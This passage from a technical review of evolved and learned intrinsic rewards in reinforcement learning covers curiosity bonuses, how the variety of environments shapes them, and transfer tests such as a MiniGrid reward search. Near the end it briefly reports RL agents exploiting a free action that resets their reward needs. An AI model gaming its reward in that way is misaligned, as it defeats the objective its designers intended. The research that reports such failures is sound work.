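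The learned reward matched this reasoning. In one lifetime where A was worth 0.2 and C 0.1, it encouraged the agent to try both in the first two episodes and return to A in the third. It discouraged visits to B throughout. The third view predicts this combination, since the search encoded what was always true of B as an aversion and the recurring uncertainty about A and C as curiosity.

In Key-Box, agents that learned from the task's reward alone never learned to open a box. The task gives no reward for the key, and because everything moves between episodes, there are more than 3 billion possible states. The learned reward led agents to the key, much as the evolved reward in Hungry-Thirsty led agents to water.

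The non-stationary task does not rely on variety between lifetimes. As Zheng and colleagues describe it in their appendix, every lifetime begins with A worth 1 and C worth −1, and the payoffs swap at the same times. A few episodes before a swap, the learned reward began to penalize the agent for its current best behaviour. The agent's choices became more random, and it adapted to the new payoffs quickly. Because the reward had captured the timing of the swaps, it made the agent more willing to try other things only on a fixed schedule, and it would be odd to call that curiosity.

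### What the memory supplies

Zheng and colleagues did help the search in one important way. They gave the reward network the agent's history, partly so that it could track how often the agent had visited a state and base a bonus on that. When they replaced it with a network that received only the current step, performance dropped in the tasks. This fits the second view, that the recency bonus in the foraging experiment made up for the model's lack of memory. The agents in Zheng and colleagues' work choose actions from the current state alone, and the reward network records which objects they have tried.

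Supplying a memory is still a much weaker hint than supplying a bonus. The network could have used the history to reward familiar places, or ignored it. In one task, it used the history to encourage exploration and to end it once the agent knew enough. In another, it used the history to anticipate a change. Built-in curiosity would have produced roughly the same drive in every task.

The drive in Empty Rooms is less clearly a general one. The four rooms have the same layout in every lifetime, and the agent always starts in the middle of the same room. The network could have learned a general drive, such as "reward any unvisited square", which would work in any building. It could also have learned a fixed tour specific to these four rooms, with a reward for each next stage. The agent's path would look almost the same on a map in either case. Moving the walls would tell the two apart, since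 only the general drive would still guide the agent through a new layout.

Zheng and colleagues tested their learned rewards on new agents instead of new layouts. In Random ABC, they swapped the agent's left and right controls, and its up and down controls. In another test, they added four diagonal moves. The reward still trained these agents because it depends on where an agent goes, not on which action takes it there. It also worked for agents that learned by Q-learning, although the search had used a different learning algorithm. So the reward was not merely compensating for one algorithm's quirks, as one might suspect from the second view, but these tests don't show whether it would work in a new layout.

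They also compared the learned reward with two methods that pass on behaviour instead. One of these, RL², trains a recurrent network over many lifetimes to choose actions directly. It did better than the learned reward when the controls stayed the same, because its agents already knew how to move around the grid at the start of each lifetime, but badly when the controls were reversed. An outer loop that can pass on behaviour may therefore produce agents that explore without any reward for exploring.

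Zheng and colleagues explicitly ask how the distribution of tasks influences the reward, and the answer differs across their four families of tasks. But the families differ in their maps, objects and length of life as well as in what varies within each family, and the researchers didn't test a narrower version of any of them. For example, they could have kept A's payoff constant and checked whether the reward for trying both objects disappeared.

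### Rewards written by language models

Recent searches leave the form of the reward open in another way, by having a large language model write it as code. *READY* (2026) traces this approach to work such as Eureka, a 2023 system in which a language model repeatedly revised a reward function after feedback from the environment. *READY* evolves reward programs for several tasks at once, with a separate population for each task, and returns one reward per task.

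Other projects restrict where the search starts or divide the work of designing the reward. In *EvoNav* (2026), which evolves rewards for robot navigation, a language model can add terms to a reward, change their weights or rewrite the formula. The search starts with variations on a reward that the researchers provide. *InterEvolve* (2026) takes a similar approach for humanoid robots that walk and handle objects, but a language model chooses the terms of the reward and a numerical optimizer tunes the constants. In the foraging experiment, people chose the terms and the search only tuned the constants.

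The method has spread beyond robots. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model wrote 50 reward functions for training another language model to reason, ten in each of five rounds. After each round, it received the earlier candidates ranked by test-set score. Because these scores guided the search, the winner's score probably overstates how well a model trained with it would do on new questions. Some searches still use a fixed list, such as the four generic drives in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026).

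Letting a language model write rewards as open-ended code doesn't make its proposals neutral, so the original objection still applies. The model's training text very probably includes papers on curiosity bonuses, so if it writes a novelty term into a reward, the idea may come from the same researchers who would otherwise have supplied it by hand.

Comparing how often novelty terms appear in proposed and surviving rewards would separate the language model's influence from that of selection. Suppose the model includes a novelty term in 20% of the rewards it writes before it has seen any results. If 20% of the surviving rewards also have one, selection has had no effect on novelty. If the share among survivors rises to 60%, selection has favoured it, regardless of where the idea came from. The model would have to write each new batch without seeing earlier scores, because otherwise its interpretation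 of why a reward did well would affect the next proposals. Repeating the comparison with one environment and then with many would measure how much variety in the environments adds to selection for novelty.

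## What happens as the environments become more alike

The three explanations of evolved curiosity predict different results as a search's environments become more alike. If variety selects for curiosity, the exploration bonus should shrink and eventually disappear. If curiosity makes up for the agent's limits, the bonus should last as long as the limits do. If the search encodes whatever the environments share, the reward should contain more specific details, because similar environments have more of them in common.

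As the environments become more alike, three things can happen, which are easy to confuse because the agent explores less in all of them. An exploration bonus may lose its value, so that agents do equally well with or without it. The reward may come to direct every agent to one known goal. Or behaviour may become fixed at birth, so that the agent no longer learns and has little use for any reward.

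### An example with four corners

An invented example helps separate these outcomes. Food is in corner 1 of a room with probability p, and otherwise it is equally likely to be in any of the other three corners. An agent lives for 20 visits and gets a meal each time it visits the corner with the food. Once it has found the food, it stays there. The search covers reward functions that reward the agent for going to corner 1, for going somewhere new, or for both.

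With only the bonus for corner 1, the agent goes there on every visit. It gets 20 meals if the food is there and none if it isn't, for an average of 20p. With only the novelty bonus, it tries the corners in random order and is equally likely to find the food on its first, second, third or fourth visit. It therefore misses 1.5 meals on average and gets 18.5, whatever the value of p. With suitable weights on both bonuses, it tries corner 1 first and then the others. It gets 20 meals if the food is in corner 1 and an average of 18 if it isn't, for an overall average of 18 + 2p.

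Adding a novelty bonus to the corner bonus therefore gains an agent (18 + 2p) − 20p = 18(1 − p) meals. Suppose the novelty bonus also makes agents lose an average of 0.9 meals per life, as it would if nine in ten left their food once to look at another corner. Adding it then produces a net gain only if 18(1 − p) is more than 0.9, which means p must be below 0.95.

| p | Corner bonus alone | Novelty bonus alone | Both | Gain from adding novelty | Gain after the cost of 0.9 |
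|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5 | 18.5 | 18.5 | 13.5 | 12.6 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 18.5 | 19 | 9 | 8.1 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 18.5 | 19.8 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 20 | 18.5 | 20 | 0 | −0.9 |

Before costs, the value of novelty falls by 13.5 meals as p rises from 0.25 to 1, while the value of adding the corner bonus to novelty rises by only 1.5 meals. The first change is much larger because novelty keeps the agent from starving beside an empty corner, whereas the corner bonus only shortens a search that would have succeeded anyway. Novelty stops being useful here only when the environments are very similar. Even when nine environments in ten have the food in corner 1, adding novelty to the corner bonus gains 1.8 meals, and adding the corner bonus to novelty gains 1.3.

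The benefit of novelty also depends on how long the agent lives. In a life of T visits, with T at least 4, novelty adds (T − 2)(1 − p) meals. With a fixed loss of 0.9 meals, an agent that lives for four visits benefits from novelty only if p is below 0.55, but one that lives for 200 visits benefits until p is above 0.995. If the loss instead grows with every visit, a longer life makes less difference. At 0.045 meals per visit, which also adds up to 0.9 over 20 visits, the threshold is 0.91 for four visits and about 0.955 for 200.

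The example probably overstates the value of novelty, because it assumes that an agent without the bonus never leaves an empty corner. Suppose instead that, until it finds food, the agent goes to one of the other corners by accident on one visit in ten. When the food isn't in corner 1, it then averages about 5.7 meals instead of none. The novelty bonus adds about 12 meals instead of 18 in those environments, and the threshold falls from 0.95 to about 0.93.

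What the search is allowed to change also affects the outcome. With p at 1, every environment is the same, but a novelty bonus may still be the best choice:

| What the outer loop can set | Best result when the food is always in corner 1 |
|---|---|
| Only the weight on novelty | 18.5 meals with the bonus, 17 with random visits |
| The weights on novelty and corner 1 | 20 meals with the corner bonus, and novelty adds nothing |
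| The agent's inborn behaviour | 20 meals from going straight to corner 1, with no reward for going there |

In the top row, the reward can't depend on which corner the agent is in, so every newborn has to search for food that has always been in the same place. The Boxes reward space of Singh and colleagues had the same restriction. In the middle row, the reward itself marks where to go, as it did when Dabney and Barto kept the goal of their three-room grid in one place. In the bottom row, the agent has nothing left to learn.

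### No longer selected for, or selected against

When p is 1 and novelty carries no penalty, an agent with both bonuses and an agent with only the corner bonus each get 20 meals, so selection neither favors nor opposes the novelty bonus. Mutations can make it stronger or weaker without affecting fitness, as long as the agent still goes to corner 1 and stays there. In a population that evolved in more varied environments, the bonus could therefore persist for many generations after it stopped being useful.

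The novelty bonus gives a net gain of 0.9 meals at p = 0.9 but a net loss of 0.9 meals at p = 1, where agents without it do better and should gradually replace the others. The bonus can also be selected against while it still helps some agents. At p = 0.97, it rescues the 3% of agents whose food is elsewhere, but this adds only 0.54 meals on average, less than the 0.9 meals lost by having the bonus.

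A single winning reward function can't show whether selection for the novelty bonus has stopped or reversed. If the bonus's weight has no effect on fitness, many reward functions tie for the highest fitness and the search reports one of them by chance, so the weights would vary widely across repeated searches. If selection works against the bonus, the weights should end up near zero or below it in most runs.

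Weak selection can look the same as no selection. At p = 0.99, food is outside corner 1 in only one lifetime out of a hundred. A novelty bonus that adds 18 meals in that lifetime and loses none in the others adds an average of 0.18 meals per lifetime. If a search tests each reward on 200 lifetimes, there is a 13% chance that none of them has food outside corner 1, and the search would then miss the benefit of novelty.

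Selection may also change the form of an exploration bonus before removing it. If the bonus does harm because agents leave their food to explore, a bonus that ends when the agent finds food would prevent that harm while keeping the benefit, so it would help at any p below 1.

### A bonus that follows from uncertainty

A bonus can also adjust to the variety of environments without any change in its weight. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2012), in *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, derived one from the agent's uncertainty about which environment it is in. Their agent starts life with a prior, which consists of the environments it may be in and their probabilities, and it updates these probabilities as it gains experience. Like the averaging agent in the two-bush example, it ignores future learning when it plans, and the bonus makes up for this:

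bonus(s, a) = β_R σ_R(s, a) + β_P √(Σ σ_P²(s′ | s, a))

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. The β terms are weights, and the σ terms measure how much the possible environments disagree. If b(θ) is the probability the agent currently gives to environment θ, and R_θ(s, a) is the average reward for the action there, then:

σ_R²(s, a) = Σ b(θ) R_θ(s, a)² − [Σ b(θ) R_θ(s, a)]²

Here the sums run over environments. The formula for σ_P² is the same, with the probability of reaching s′ in place of the reward.

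Suppose the prior contains a single environment. Each sum then has one term, with probability 1, so σ_R² = R² − R² = 0, and σ_P² is 0 for the same reason. The bonus is therefore zero for every action from birth, whatever the weights. This holds even if outcomes in the environment are random, because the formula measures only uncertainty about their odds. A visit-count bonus would still reward the agent for trying each action, although the agent already knows everything about the environment.

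The σ terms come from Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be far from its average. For example, a quantity can be ten or more standard deviations from its average at most 1% of the time. Sorg and colleagues use this to calculate how wrong the agent's average model could plausibly be, and make the bonus large enough to cover that error. The agent then overrates options it is unsure about, tries them and learns what they are worth. When the possible environments are identical, the average model has no such error, so no bonus is needed.

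In the two-bush example, such a bonus can fade while its weight, β_R, stays the same. The second bush gives 1 unit of fitness per day in a fraction p of environments and nothing in the rest, so its σ_R is √(p(1 − p)). If β_R is about 1.4, the agent tries this bush instead of the reliable first one when p is above about 0.13, the point at which trying it becomes worthwhile in a ten-day life. The bonus is then about 0.7 when p is 0.5, about 0.14 when p is 0.99 and zero when p is 1. A researcher who measured only β_R would therefore find no change in curiosity as the environments became more alike.

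Sorg and colleagues point out that experience can also make this bonus larger. In the four-corner example with p = 0.9, σ_R is 0.30 for corner 1 and 0.18 for each of the others. If the agent finds corner 1 empty, the others are equally likely to have the food, and σ_R for each rises to 0.47. Once the agent finds the food, σ_R drops to zero everywhere. After finding corner 1 empty, the agent would search the other corners even without the bonus, since they already have a higher expected reward under its average model. It needs the bonus only if a safe option, such as the first bush, could keep it from trying anything else.

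#### Changing what the agent knows

One experiment in the same paper varies how much the agent knows about a single environment, a chain of five states. Moving forward earns nothing until the agent reaches the far end, where each further attempt earns 1. Going back to the start always earns 0.2. The agent slips one time in five and gets the result of the other action. It does best by always trying to go forward, but it has to pass up the smaller reward to find this out.

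Sorg and colleagues gave agents three different priors. These are the mean total rewards over 1,000 steps, from 500 runs:

| What the agent doesn't know | No bonus | Variance bonus | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One slip probability, shared by both actions | 3,642 | 3,645 | 3 |
| A separate slip probability for each action | 3,257 | 3,637 | 380 |
| The result of every action in every state | 3,078 | 3,465 | 387 |

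The standard errors are roughly 20 to 50, so the gain of 3 is indistinguishable from zero. The bonus barely helps an agent that already knows nearly everything about its environment. Most of the benefit appears when the agent has two unknown slip probabilities instead of one, so the benefit doesn't grow steadily as the agent knows less.

The real environment was the same in all three conditions, so whether curiosity is useful in an environment can depend on what the newborn agent knows about it. If evolution narrows the distribution but can't pass on knowledge of the world, each newborn is as ignorant as before, and the curiosity bonus may remain valuable.

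Sorg and colleagues also found that a bonus can be nearly useless in varied environments. In Hunt the Wumpus, the monster and the pits are in new places in each life. The agent can smell the monster from the next square and feel a breeze near a pit. Each square has a 20% chance of containing a pit. Killing the monster gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives a reward of -0.01.

With no bonus, the agent averaged 0.266 per life. The best variance bonus raised this to 0.508, while the better of two visit-count bonuses, β/n, raised it only to 0.293. The best weight on the visit-count bonus was 0.012, barely more than the penalty for a step. With larger weights the agent did very badly, because it spent most of its time on safe actions that taught it nothing, such as turning in circles. A search limited to visit-count bonuses would therefore have found almost no curiosity, even though learning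 about the environment was essential in this distribution. The variance bonus worked because it reflected what a smell or a breeze implied about squares the agent hadn't visited.

Even with the variance bonus, the agent sometimes needlessly kept looking for pits after it had located the monster. In narrower distributions, this kind of needless exploration could turn selection against an exploration bonus.

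The right amount of exploration also depends on the goal. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that the guarantee for the variance bonus is measured against the best behaviour in the agent's actual environment. Another bonus has a guarantee measured against the best planner that starts from the same prior, a standard that takes less experience to meet. Evolution is closer to the second case, because the optimal reward maximizes average fitness over the agent's whole life, including the time it spends learning. The evolved bonus might therefore be smaller than the one Sorg and colleagues needed for their proof.

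### When behaviour becomes fixed at birth

An outer loop that can change behaviour directly may remove learning altogether. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, studied when this happens, using a gambling machine with two arms. One arm always pays 0. The other has an average payoff μ, which stays the same for the agent's lifetime of T pulls but varies between lifetimes. Across lifetimes, μ has mean −1 and standard deviation σ_p, which measures how much the environments differ. Individual payoffs vary around μ with standard deviation σ_l, so a larger σ_l means the agent needs more pulls to learn whether the arm is good.

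The best strategy is to try the uncertain arm n times and then choose one arm for the rest of the lifetime. Its expected total payoff is:

−n + 𝔼[(T − n) × μ × p(μ̂ > 0)]

The agent loses 1 on average each time it tries the uncertain arm. After n trials, it has T − n pulls left, and it uses that arm for them if its estimate μ̂ is above zero. The best n is zero if the environments differ too little, since the arm is then almost never worth using, or if payoffs are so noisy that the agent can't learn enough in the time available. Lange and Sprekeler found a sharp boundary between conditions where the best agent explores and conditions where it never does.

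When payoffs have no noise, one pull of the uncertain arm reveals μ. That pull is worthwhile in a life of at least four pulls if σ_p is 2, about 13 if σ_p is 1, and about 237 if σ_p is 0.5. As σ_p approaches zero, the necessary lifetime grows without limit. In a life of 100 pulls, exploring becomes worthwhile when σ_p reaches about 0.58, although the uncertain arm is then the better one in only about 4% of lifetimes. As in the four-corner example, a small chance of a lasting benefit can justify some exploration.

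Lange and Sprekeler then trained neural networks to see whether an outer loop would find these strategies. They used RL², in which an agent learns within its lifetime only through the network's memory. To measure exploration, they tested the networks on machines where the uncertain arm was always worse and counted how often each network pulled it. The networks behaved much as the mathematics predicted. Some learned from experience, while others always chose the safe arm, even when the uncertain arm was better. With longer lifetimes, the networks learned in a wider range of conditions.

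Close to the boundary, the outcome depended partly on chance. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks for lifetimes of 100 pulls, under conditions where exploring was slightly better, but some of the networks never explored. Exploring and not exploring are both local optima, meaning that small changes to either strategy make it worse, so a gradual search can get stuck with the inferior one. If the same is true of evolution, a population might keep exploring for a while after its environments became too similar, or fail to start again once they became varied.

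A lack of exploration is also poor evidence that environments are alike, because short lifetimes can cause it too. Lange and Sprekeler trained agents in a six-by-six grid with three invisible goals. A small reward was always in the same place, a medium reward was in one of five places and a large reward was in one of 11. After reaching a goal, the agent returned to the start and could try for another reward. Agents trained for lifetimes of 10 steps walked straight to the small reward every time. Those trained for lifetimes of 20 or 50 steps explored more of the grid and went after the less certain rewards. The goals varied in the same way for all the agents, so only the length of life can explain the difference. Lange and Sprekeler suspect that in a changing environment, how long knowledge stays accurate has a similar effect.

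These experiments studied exploration in networks that didn't need a reward for exploring, but the two-armed machine still suggests when a search over rewards would select against curiosity. Each trial of the uncertain arm loses 1 on average, so when σ_p is near zero, any bonus large enough to make the agent try it lowers fitness. In the four-corner example with p at 1, however, a novelty bonus can be harmless, because the agent finds food on its first visit and stays there.

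#### Evolving rewards and behaviour together

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, evolved simulated organisms that inherited both an evaluation network, which rated their situation, and an action network, which chose what to do and learned from the ratings. They found that populations were more likely to survive to the end of the simulation with both learning and evolution than with either alone. This supports the use of inherited rewards, but they compared ways of adapting rather than narrow and varied environments.

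With both networks, evolution can make organisms like food, so that they learn to approach it, or it can make them approach food from birth. If the action network is good enough at birth, some of the ratings may no longer matter. For example, an organism that avoids predators by instinct may never get close enough to learn from its rating of them. Mutations could then change that rating without affecting fitness. But if an organism keeps learning, its ratings of things it meets every day still matter, because a bad one can train it out of a good instinct.

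Biologists use the term Baldwin effect for a behaviour that individuals first have to learn and that later becomes genetically fixed. A well-known 1987 simulation by Hinton and Nowlan was meant to show this, but Fontanari and Santos (2017) argue in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* that it really showed how easily selection favours the ability to learn. They also estimated how likely the learned behaviour is to become innate in the same scenario, and how long this takes. With some settings, learning made it more likely by several orders of magnitude. By helping individuals find a good behaviour and survive, curiosity could therefore give evolution time to make that behaviour innate. If the environments stay alike, their descendants may no longer need to explore, and curiosity could disappear.

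### Preferences for intermediate things

Economists have asked the related question of why evolution would make people care about intermediate things such as food and sex. In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) answer that it is because people don't fully understand how the world works. They also try to explain why evolution might produce preferences that seem irrational. Their leading example is that people's preferences often depend on tempting options they don't choose.

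Sorg illustrates the argument with the fear of snakes, which may persist even after someone has learned that a particular snake is harmless. People can't always tell snakes apart, and someone who tests the belief that a dangerous snake is harmless may not live to correct it. Inheriting a general fear can therefore be better than relying entirely on one's own judgement.

Intermediate preferences can still be useful when environments become alike. In the four-corner example with p at 1, an agent that doesn't know where the food is benefits from an intermediate preference for corner 1. The narrow distribution makes this preference more useful, because the food is always in that corner. An agent that already knows where the food is needs only a preference for eating.

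As the environments become more alike, a specific drive, such as a preference for a particular place or object, becomes more reliable. A generic drive, such as a preference for novelty, becomes less useful if the specific drive already leads the agent to what it needs. Inherited knowledge can replace both, but a liking for corner 1 may be easier to pass on through evolution than an understanding of why corner 1 matters.

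A preference is still more flexible than a fixed action. An agent that likes food can learn a new route when something blocks the old one, whereas an agent with an inborn sequence of movements may walk into the obstacle. When the environments are all identical, this flexibility has no benefit, and the agent wastes time learning. Even a little variety, such as an obstacle in a different place, could make the preference worth keeping.

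### Limited agents in a single environment

Some of an agent's limits keep an exploration bonus useful even if all environments are identical. The simplest is that a newborn agent knows nothing about the world. Singh and colleagues say that a simple fitness-based reward would be enough if agents could learn for long enough in an unchanging environment, with a method guaranteed to find the best behaviour. But fitness depends on the whole lifetime, including the time before the agent has learned. A bonus that helps each newborn find food sooner can therefore increase fitness in every generation, even if the food is always in the same place.

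Inheriting a map or an instinct would remove this benefit, but it wouldn't help with other limits, such as poor memory. Suppose every agent is born into the same four-corner room, where the food moves after each meal to one of the other three corners, chosen at random. An agent that forgets where it has looked and picks corners at random needs four visits per meal on average. A recency bonus that makes it check the corners in turn cuts this to two. Neither a bonus for a particular corner nor an instinct to go there would help, because an agent that always goes to the same corner eats at most once.

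An agent that remembers which corners it has checked can achieve the same two visits per meal without a bonus. The recency bonus stops being useful when the agent gets a better memory, and making the environments more alike doesn't change how useful it is. The foraging experiments with a hidden worm show the same pattern. In the version with a visible worm, a recency bonus helped agents that couldn't plan far enough ahead to reach the worm.

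An exploration bonus has no value for an agent that plans perfectly from correct initial beliefs. Narrowing the distribution of environments removes this agent's need to explore, but the value of the bonus stays at zero. If variety selects for curiosity, the bonus's value should therefore change only for agents that are limited in some way.

None of the experiments described so far varies breadth alone and measures how the evolved exploration bonus changes. Lange and Sprekeler come closest. They varied σ_p while keeping the lifetime and the noise the same, but they measured how much the agents explored, and their outer loop did not search over rewards. The chain experiment measures how much a bonus helps, but it varies the agent's beliefs, not the environments. Sorg and colleagues chose the best weight for each prior in that experiment but did not report the weights. Their results therefore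 show that the bonus helped agents less when they knew more, but not whether a search would have made the bonus smaller.

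## Whether an evolved reward works in environments the search never used

A search scores each reward only in the environments it uses, so the reward that scores best there may fail elsewhere. In the earlier example with five kinds of object, a search where berries are always edible would choose the drive to eat only berries. Agents with that drive would starve wherever berries are not edible, while curious agents would still find food. We would expect generic drives to keep working in new environments where specific drives fail.

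Testing whether an evolved reward works outside the environments used in the search requires a new environment, not just new agents. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning (2026)* tests its best evolved reward schedule by training agents again from ten new random seeds, which fix the random numbers in a training run, such as the agent's initial weights. New seeds can show that the schedule's success wasn't luck, but not that it would work on another task. The tests by Zheng and colleagues changed the agents but not the grids, so they don't show this either.

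### Four drives and two training tasks

In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, a November 2026 preprint, Chase Metoyer tested a searched reward on a new task. The tasks come from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds where the agent sees only nearby squares. Metoyer searched for rewards on DoorKey, where the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on the other side, and on UnlockPickup, where it has to unlock a door and pick up a box in the next room.

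Each candidate reward gives the agent four needs, and each need responds to one kind of event: seeing a view that is new in the current episode, picking something up, dropping something, or toggling a door or box. Toggling a door includes opening, closing and unlocking it. A need h is a number between 0 and 1 that starts every episode at 0.5 and changes at each step:

h ← clip(h + g − s e)

Here e is 1 if the event has just happened and 0 otherwise, s is how much the event relieves the need, and g is how fast the need grows back. "Clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. The reward for the step is the fall in a weighted sum of squares:

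r = V(before) − V(after), where V = w₁h₁² + w₂h₂² + w₃h₃² + w₄h₄²

Each need has a weight w, a relief s and a refill rate g, which makes twelve parameters in all. A negative weight penalizes relieving the need. Agents learn by PPO from the sum of this reward and the task's own reward.

Metoyer ran two searches of 120 candidates each. One drew its candidates at random. The other used CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that draws each generation from a bell-shaped distribution, then moves and reshapes it towards the best candidates. Every candidate trained agents on both tasks with three seeds per task, for about two million steps per run. The three best candidates from each search were then run with ten new seeds per task, bringing the total to 1,560 training runs. A candidate's score was its agents' success rate averaged over the whole of training, so both faster learning and a higher final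 success rate raised it.

The ranking changed on the fresh seeds. The reward that Metoyer selected from CMA-ES fell from 0.692 to 0.596, while the best one from random search rose from 0.610 to 0.632. Picking the highest of many noisy scores tends to favor lucky ones, which may explain the fall but doesn't explain the rise.

Metoyer put the protocol in a public repository on 28 October 2026, before the search began. It specified KeyCorridor as the task for the transfer test and set the main statistical comparisons, so Metoyer couldn't choose them after seeing which ones gave favorable results. Metoyer selected KeyCorridor using a fixed rule that excluded tasks on which standard agents scored below 0.05 or above 0.85. KeyCorridor barely qualified, with a score of 0.053, and the other three candidates were too easy or too hard.

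### What the selected reward pays for

The reward from CMA-ES has positive weights on all four events. A single pickup, drop or toggle empties its need, which never refills, so only the first of each earns anything in an episode. Since every need starts at 0.5, the payment for emptying it then is a quarter of its weight. The reward from random search pays for fewer things:

| Event | CMA-ES reward: payment for the first event | Random-search reward: payment for the first event |
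|---|---|---|
| New view | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Pickup | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Drop | 0.24 | Slightly below zero |
| Toggle | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The CMA-ES reward suits the two training tasks because both involve one key and one locked door. It rewards the agent for picking up the key and for unlocking the door, and then stops, so the agent gains nothing by repeatedly opening and closing the door. The reward for dropping an object may help in UnlockPickup, because a MiniGrid agent can carry only one object and has to drop the key before it can pick up the box.

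Other candidates show a similar pattern. Randomly drawn candidates with a positive weight on toggling scored 0.204 on average, compared with 0.068 for those with a negative weight. Candidates whose pickup and toggle needs never refilled also tended to do better. Metoyer estimates that about one random draw in sixteen gets the signs and refills of these two needs right, which may be why random search kept up with CMA-ES.

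The third view predicts a reward like this, since it encodes the steps that the training tasks share. The reward also contains some curiosity. Of its four needs, only the need for new views refills, taking about 258 steps to go from empty to full. But the agent loses reward as that need grows, so a later new view mostly makes up for the loss. The total reward from the four needs can't exceed 0.64 over an episode. Metoyer didn't test the reward without the term for new views, so it isn't clear how much that term contributed.

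### Results on the held-out task

KeyCorridor has several closed doors. The agent has to open the door of a side room to get the key, then unlock another door to reach its target. Metoyer trained 20 new agents with each reward on each task. The comparison included a novelty bonus and a hand-designed reward from Metoyer's earlier work, which on KeyCorridor pays for picking up the key and opening the locked door, but not for other pickups or doors. These are the mean scores, with the number of agents that solved the task in brackets:

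| Reward added to the task's own | KeyCorridor (held out) | DoorKey (training) | UnlockPickup (training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004 (0) | 0.286 (8) | 0.003 (0) |
| Novelty bonus | 0.064 (0) | 0.603 (17) | 0.006 (0) |
| Best from random search | 0.298 (0) | 0.867 (20) | 0.294 (3) |
| Best from CMA-ES | 0.457 (4) | 0.837 (20) | 0.349 (8) |
| Hand-designed | 0.768 (20) | 0.903 (20) | 0.073 (1) |

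An agent counts as having solved a task if its success rate averages at least 90% at the end of training. The CMA-ES reward raised the score on the new task from almost zero to 0.457, but only four of the 20 agents trained with it solved the task. All 20 agents trained with the reward that named the key and the locked door solved it.

Metoyer suggests an explanation but didn't test it. The CMA-ES function gives a reward only for the first door an agent opens. In KeyCorridor this may be the door of the side room, which leaves no reward for opening the locked door. The hand-designed function keeps encouraging the agent until it opens the right one. The two functions differ both in which events they count and in whether the need to open doors refills, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

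Each training task has only one door, so a reward for opening any door and a reward for opening the locked door encourage the same behaviour there. Training on these tasks therefore could not have favoured the locked-door reward. The reward space also couldn't represent the difference between the two rewards.

Of the five rewards tested on KeyCorridor, the hand-designed one was the most specific and did best, because it referred to the right objects. This complicates the expectation that generic drives carry over to new environments and specific ones don't. A drive for keys should carry over to any environment where keys still open doors that matter for the task. The novelty bonus was the most generic reward and scored only 0.064, but its weight was fixed at 0.001, whereas the searches had tuned twelve parameters, so a better-tuned bonus might have done better.

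The searched drives are also less general than the name "generic" suggests. They are not tied to a particular key or door, but they depend on the agent being able to pick things up and toggle them. In a game without doors or boxes, the reward for toggling would be useless.

Metoyer found that the CMA-ES reward did not do significantly better than the random-search reward on the training tasks, but it did on KeyCorridor, scoring 0.457 against 0.298. Rewards that perform about equally during a search can therefore perform differently elsewhere, and the search does not favor the one that transfers better. The CMA-ES reward may have done better because it rewards the agent for pickups and drops, which the random-search reward hardly does. In KeyCorridor, too, the agent has to drop the key before it can pick up its target.

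Giving the agent a new action can also turn a familiar environment into a new one. Metoyer retrained agents with the CMA-ES reward on DoorKey and gave them a free action that reset their needs. Their mean score was 0.136, compared with 0.829 without the action and 0.286 for agents trained with the task's reward alone. None of the candidates had faced this action during the search. Metoyer concludes that selection can act only against failures that occur in the environments the search uses. The resulting recommendation is to include foreseeable exploits in those environments, along with tasks that differ in structure, such as mazes with several doors.

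The transfer result comes from one learning algorithm and one held-out task, which belongs to the same collection as the training tasks. The work is a preprint by a single author. The public protocol makes selective reporting less likely, but a second held-out task might still give a different result. Metoyer used two training tasks throughout, so the experiment doesn't show whether searching on more would have produced a reward that transferred better.

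### How breadth affects discovered learning rules

More direct evidence on breadth comes from searches for learning rules rather than rewards. A learning rule determines how an agent changes in response to experience. People wrote the Q-learning rule by hand, but an outer loop can instead search for a rule by training many agents with each version and keeping the changes that make them learn better.

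*Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms (2021)* compares an evolutionary search on one task with a search on two. The first search used only CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a cart, and found a version of Q-learning without the discount factor γ. The second added a lunar-landing task and found the standard version, which includes γ. Both searches reached the highest possible performance on their own tasks, so the training scores did not show that the first rule was incomplete.

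Jackson, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design*, varied the number of environments more systematically. They drew sets of up to 1,024 levels from a random generator of grid worlds, searched for a learning rule on each set, and tested the rules on MinAtar's four simplified Atari games. Rules from larger sets scored higher (p < 0.05), and the correlation between set size and score was also significant in three of the four games. All the random levels came from the same generator, so the larger sets didn't contain better levels on average.

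The choice of levels could matter more than their number. Five handmade levels produced a better rule than 64 random ones, and in the game Asterix that rule also did better than one produced from 1,024 random levels. The handmade levels emphasized chance events and rewards that depend on much earlier actions, and their time limits ranged from 50 to 2,000 steps. Many random levels may add little variety because they require much the same behaviour. But the handmade levels may also have helped because they were harder or more like the test games.

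Jackson and colleagues also found a way to choose useful levels automatically. On each level, they trained one agent with the learned rule and another with A2C, a standard hand-written algorithm, and calculated:

regret = final score with A2C − final score with the learned rule

High regret means that an agent can learn the level but the current rule handles it badly. An impossible level has no regret, since both agents fail on it. The researchers ranked 10,000 levels by regret and searched for a new rule on the highest-ranked ones. At every set size, this worked better than using the same number of random levels, although the advantage shrank as the sets grew to include levels with lower regret.

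The full method, GROOVE, updates the selection of levels throughout the search. Across 57 Atari games, the rule it found scored higher than a rule found using random levels in 39 and lower in 17. The two tied on Montezuma's Revenge, a game known for requiring extensive exploration. Both rules performed worse than the best hand-designed algorithms. Every training level was a simple grid, so the results may not hold for searches on more complex environments.

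In a much larger search, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025, *disco rl*) first discovered a rule called Disco57 on 57 Atari games. They then added two more collections of environments, ProcGen and DMLab-30, and discovered a second rule, Disco103, on all 103 environments. They report that performance improves with the number, variety and complexity of the environments, and with the total amount of experience.

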